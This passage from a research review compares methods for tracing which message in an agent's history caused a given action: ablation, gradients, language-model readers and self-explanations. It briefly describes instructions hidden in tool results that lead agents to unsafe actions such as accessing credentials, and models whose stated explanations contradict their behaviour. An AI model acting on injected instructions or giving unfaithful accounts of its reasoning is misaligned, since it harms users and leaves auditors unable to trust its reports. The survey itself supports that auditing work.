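| Unsafe action | 0.541 | 0.341 | 0.356 |
| Refusal | 0.697 | 0.154 | 0.501 |
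| All | 0.537 | 0.369 | 0.379 |

Leave-one-out performs best overall, while prefix gain does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the text of the history. On actions that carry out the task, however, prefix gain is far ahead.

### Why the order reverses

The distance between a cause and the action may affect the results, because leave-one-out gives little credit to a message that later messages restate. The next table separates causes immediately before the action from those further back.

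| Action | Adjacent: leave-one-out | Adjacent: prefix gain | Further back: leave-one-out | Further back: prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 0.469 |
| Unsafe action | 0.852 | 0.413 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| Refusal | 0.946 | 0.180 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| All | 0.924 | 0.454 | 0.301 | 0.317 |

The perfect scores come from 117 easy histories in which only a system message and the user's request precede the action. Across all three kinds of action, leave-one-out's lead comes entirely from histories in which the cause comes immediately before the action. When the cause is further back, the two methods nearly tie.

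Leave-one-out and prefix gain always give the last message the same score, so they must differ on adjacent causes because they score earlier messages differently. Leave-one-out gives restated messages low scores, so the last message tends to score highest. Under prefix gain, an earlier message often scores higher than the last one.

But distance doesn't explain the reversal. Among causes further back, prefix gain still leads on task actions and trails on the other two kinds, so the kind of cause must matter as well.

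The cause of a task action is typically the user's request. By the time the agent acts, its tool calls and their results may have restated most of that request, so deleting it changes little. Prefix gain is calculated for the request before this restatement happens. Leave-one-out's score of 0.120 is probably worse than random guessing in histories this short. An instruction hidden in a tool result may lead to an unsafe action with less restatement in between, which would explain why leave-one-out does better on unsafe actions.

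Refusals need another explanation, because prefix gain fails on them even when the cause is adjacent. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the cause's rank, is 0.554 in those cases. Because the cause rarely ranked first, this means it usually ranked second. The first message in the history may often have ranked first instead. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" uses stock wording, and a first message that establishes the setting may make such wording much more likely than it was with no context. Chen and colleagues don't report which messages ranked first, so this is a guess. They also don't name the model that computed the log-probabilities, and the choice of model may account for some of the weakness.

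For some unsafe actions, the labels also mark messages other than the root cause. An attack chain contains the messages through which an attacker's influence spreads, and an execution chain contains the steps that carry out the harm. In one example, several turns build a pretext, a later user instruction is the root cause, and tool calls then lead to the agent accessing credentials. The table shows the average share of a chain that each method ranked in its top three.

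| Chain | Collection | Histories | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | AgentDojo | 30 | 0.233 | 0.000 |
| Attack | Stage | 85 | 0.214 | 0.469 |
| Attack | Canary | 12 | 0.292 | 0.625 |
| Execution | AgentDojo | 94 | 0.804 | 0.420 |
| Execution | Stage | 70 | 0.635 | 0.261 |
| Execution | Canary | 50 | 0.897 | 0.660 |

Leave-one-out is good at finding the steps that carried out the harm. Prefix gain is better at finding the build-up to the harm in Stage and Canary, although it found none in AgentDojo. Leave-one-out alone could easily mislead someone investigating how a multi-turn attack began.

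### Starting from an auditor's question

An agent's reason for cancelling a booking differs from its reason for choosing that particular booking, so a single labelled cause can't serve every audit. Liu and colleagues therefore built A³Bench, which pairs each action with a question. Its 1,396 questions cover which policy governed an action, where one of its parameters came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what caused an unsafe action. The histories come from AgentDojo and from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The main test uses 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1. In the full GPT-4.1 set, the median history has 23 steps, and the source is typically five steps before the action.

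GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases they both checked. However, for 17.6% of all the labels, at least one reviewer flagged that another message was also a plausible source. The reviewers settled these cases by discussion.

The method that Liu and colleagues propose computes gradients on a small open model. A template first turns the question into an alternative action. For a question about a ZIP code, the alternative is to act without committing to that ZIP code. With the two actions labelled A and B after the history, the target J is the logit of the real action's label minus that of the alternative's, averaged over both orders. Each token gets a weight, and each message a score:

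w(i) = ‖∂J/∂xᵢ‖₁ · exp(R(i)/τ)

score(message) = (1/√m) · Σ w(i)

The first factor is the token's saliency, here the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. R(i) is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and m is the number of tokens in the message. The constant τ controls how much the question's wording matters. At τ = 0.1, a token with a similarity of 0.3 gets 7.4 times the weight of an equally salient token with a similarity of 0.1. At τ = 1, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. The embeddings come from before the first layer, so R is mostly higher for words that resemble those in the question.

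The table compares this method with three others and gives the time per question.

| Method | Hit@1, Qwen3.5-2B | Hit@1, Granite 3.3-2B | Hit@1, SmolLM3-3B | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.424 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 64 forward | 9.9–16.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.452 | 0.325 | 0.343 | 41 forward | 9.6–12.9 |
| Prefix gain | 0.259 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 41 forward | 6.1–7.1 |
| Gradient with question | 0.378 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1–2.8 |

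The gradient method was the fastest on all three models and the most accurate on two. On Qwen, the third, leave-one-out ranked the source first more often. Judging by the number of passes, prefix gain appears to have run every prefix separately. Caching would remove most of that work, so prefix gain could probably run much faster than it did here.

With Granite, prefix gain ranked the source first only once in 1,041 questions, but in the top three 42% of the time. The first unit in the history, scored against an empty context, probably took first place almost every time. This would also explain why prefix gain needed as many passes as leave-one-out, since measuring from an empty context requires one extra pass. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem by starting at the second message, so the result may be due more to the starting point than to revealing the history in order.

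### What the question adds

ContextCite, leave-one-out and prefix gain did not take the question as input. They explained the whole action, but the benchmark scored them on one aspect of it. Liu and colleagues also added the components of their method one at a time, which helps show how much including the question mattered. The table gives MRR.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
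|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Plain gradient, summed over each message | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| + division by √m | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| + contrast derived from the question | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| + similarity to the question's words | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Summed plain gradients scored lower than ContextCite on every model and beat leave-one-out only on Granite. Dividing by the square root of the length raised scores on Granite and SmolLM enough to beat both ablation methods, even without using the question, but it lowered scores on Qwen. Using the question then raised scores by between 0.10 and 0.20. On Qwen, even the complete method beat leave-one-out by less than 0.01.

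The headline improvement of up to 40.9% in MRR therefore comes from comparing a method that was given the question with methods that weren't. A fairer test would use the same A/B contrast as the target for leave-one-out, which could compute J as easily as the log-probability of the call. The templates also match the benchmark's four kinds of question, so an auditor with a different kind of question would need to write a new template.

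The method's rankings depend on the question asked. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept 40 histories and their actions fixed and changed only the question. MRR for the original source was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.355 with a different kind of question that had a different source. For that last question's own source, MRR was 0.695. In a second test, they kept the kind of question the same but asked about a different parameter of the same action, and MRR fell from 0.515 to 0.180.

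### Proxies that outperform the model that acted

GPT-4.1's internals are not available, so every score in these tables comes from a proxy model. Liu and colleagues tested several proxies on 255 questions about actions by an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They measured how often each proxy would have produced the same tool calls as Qwen3.5-9B, then compared this with how well the proxy's scores matched the labels.

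Models that agreed more with Qwen3.5-9B's actions weren't consistently better at finding the labelled sources. Two Granite models agreed with those actions much less than Qwen3.5-9B itself did when run again, but their gradients found the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B's gradients did. Leave-one-out rankings didn't improve steadily with agreement either.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a useful proxy need not behave like the model that acted. This is correct if the goal is to find the messages a careful reader would mark. But if the labels recorded what had influenced Qwen3.5-9B, that model's own gradients should predict them best. Gradients are noisy, so the result doesn't prove that the labels miss the influence, but a proxy's success on this benchmark is still poor evidence that its scores describe the model that acted. Testing whether they do would require removing the proxy's top-ranked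 messages and rerunning that model.

### Asking a language model to read the history

Instead of computing scores, an auditor can give the history to a capable language model and ask where the action came from. On the same 1,041 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the labelled source 60.4% of the time, GPT-4.1 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6%. Liu and colleagues reached 64.5% by combining their three small models. The 95% intervals for Claude (57.3% to 63.6%) and the combination (61.2% to 67.8%) overlap. The combination took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1, but they ran on different hardware.

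The winning system combines gradient rankings from the three small models with a language model, Qwen3.5-4B. When all three small models rank the same message first, which happens for 38% of questions, the system accepts that message and is right 77% of the time. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-4B reads the history and chooses from the messages that any of the three ranked in its top three. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with a simple vote over the rankings lowers accuracy to 57.2%, below Claude. Without a shortlist, Qwen3.5-4B scores 53.9%.

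The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of question.

| Question | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action | 0.859 | 0.543 |
| How an earlier failure led to it | 0.416 | 0.222 |
| Where a parameter came from | 0.365 | 0.677 |
| What lay behind an unsafe action | 0.948 | 0.988 |

On policy questions, Claude often chose a general statement of what the agent could do instead of the specific rule. The combined system did badly on parameter questions because it often chose a later copy of the value instead of its first appearance. In one case, an agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order, used it to change the address on another order, and then updated the customer's account. Asked where the ZIP code first appeared, the combined system picked the change to the other order, while Claude picked the lookup. Choosing a later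 mention accounted for 73% of the combined system's mistakes on parameter questions. This is provenance collapse again, and the gradient formula does not distinguish the first mention of a value from its reuse.

Language models have a mixed record on the related task of finding the step that made a run fail. *Causal Agent Replay* puts the best step-level accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, at about 14%. In *ReCast* (2026), a Qwen model that examines the steps one at a time scores 17% to 32% on Who&When and a second benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were 56% to 59% accurate on 311 failed runs of a text-game agent. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

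Xu and Gao also show that such scores can be misleading. Each run in their dataset contained one deliberately inserted error. A simple word-based classifier found it every time, even though it saw each step separately and couldn't check one against another, which finding an error is supposed to require. Models fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but mostly by learning that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of models without fine-tuning fell by at most 9.

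The last-message rule is a similar check on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. It scores 50% on refusals, so a method can reach that score on them using only a message's position.

### Why reading is not measuring

Suppose two models each produced the refund history word for word. One needed the policy to issue the refund, while the other had learned in training that airlines refund insured bookings and would have issued it anyway. Reading the transcript can't distinguish the models, because the text is the same for both. Deleting the policy and recomputing the refund call's log-probability under each model would tell them apart.

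Using the original model as the reader doesn't solve this. GPT-4.1 took the actions in the main A³Bench test, yet it identified their sources less often than Claude did. When someone asks GPT-4.1 where an action came from, it performs a new task on a new input, so its answer is a prediction about the earlier run rather than a record of it.

Proxy scores have the same limitation. They are informative about the proxy, but they depend only on the transcript and the proxy's weights, so they would also be identical for the two models in the refund case.

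Reading the record is still the right way to answer some questions. It can show where the ZIP code 77242 first appeared, and the answer doesn't depend on which model acted. An auditor also has to read the policy to check whether an agent had a valid basis for a refund. Problems arise when people treat such answers as explanations of why the model acted.

### The agent's own account

Many histories include the agent's reasoning, which often names its sources. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that relies heavily on these mentions to repair faulty agent instructions and knowledge bases. A language model reads the log backwards from the response, using phrases such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base) to find the source of a mistake. It identified the right step in 72.7% of cases on 60 synthetic histories. The phrases are useful leads, but the synthetic test doesn't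 show whether a real agent relied on the source it named.

Researchers test a model's explanation of its answer by changing the input and comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. In their example, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from wanting to help to wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

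For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was close to zero, so a mention was almost no evidence that the word had mattered. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. Another form of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still tended not to mention those words in their explanations, so a model can have the relevant information and leave it out. The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly or not at all to a different kind of insertion.

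In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used attribution to score the words of a question twice, once with the model's answer as the target and once with its explanation. For two small Llama models, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11 to 0.22 with the ablation method LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. Training could raise the agreement, but a gain under one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is unfaithful, because an explanation is longer than an answer and may depend on more of the question.

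Larger models seem to be better at finding edits that change their own predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit an input just enough to change their prediction, and the larger models were much more likely to succeed.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

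gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outside reader lacks, an advantage over asking another model to read the transcript.

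Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contradicting its explanation.

These experiments used short questions with a few possible answers, so the percentages may not apply to agents. An auditor can still apply the approach to agents by using replay to test the reason an agent gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes existing faithfulness tests for overlooking how answers and explanations vary between runs, and warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The auditor should therefore compare repeated runs in which the agent is not asked to explain itself.
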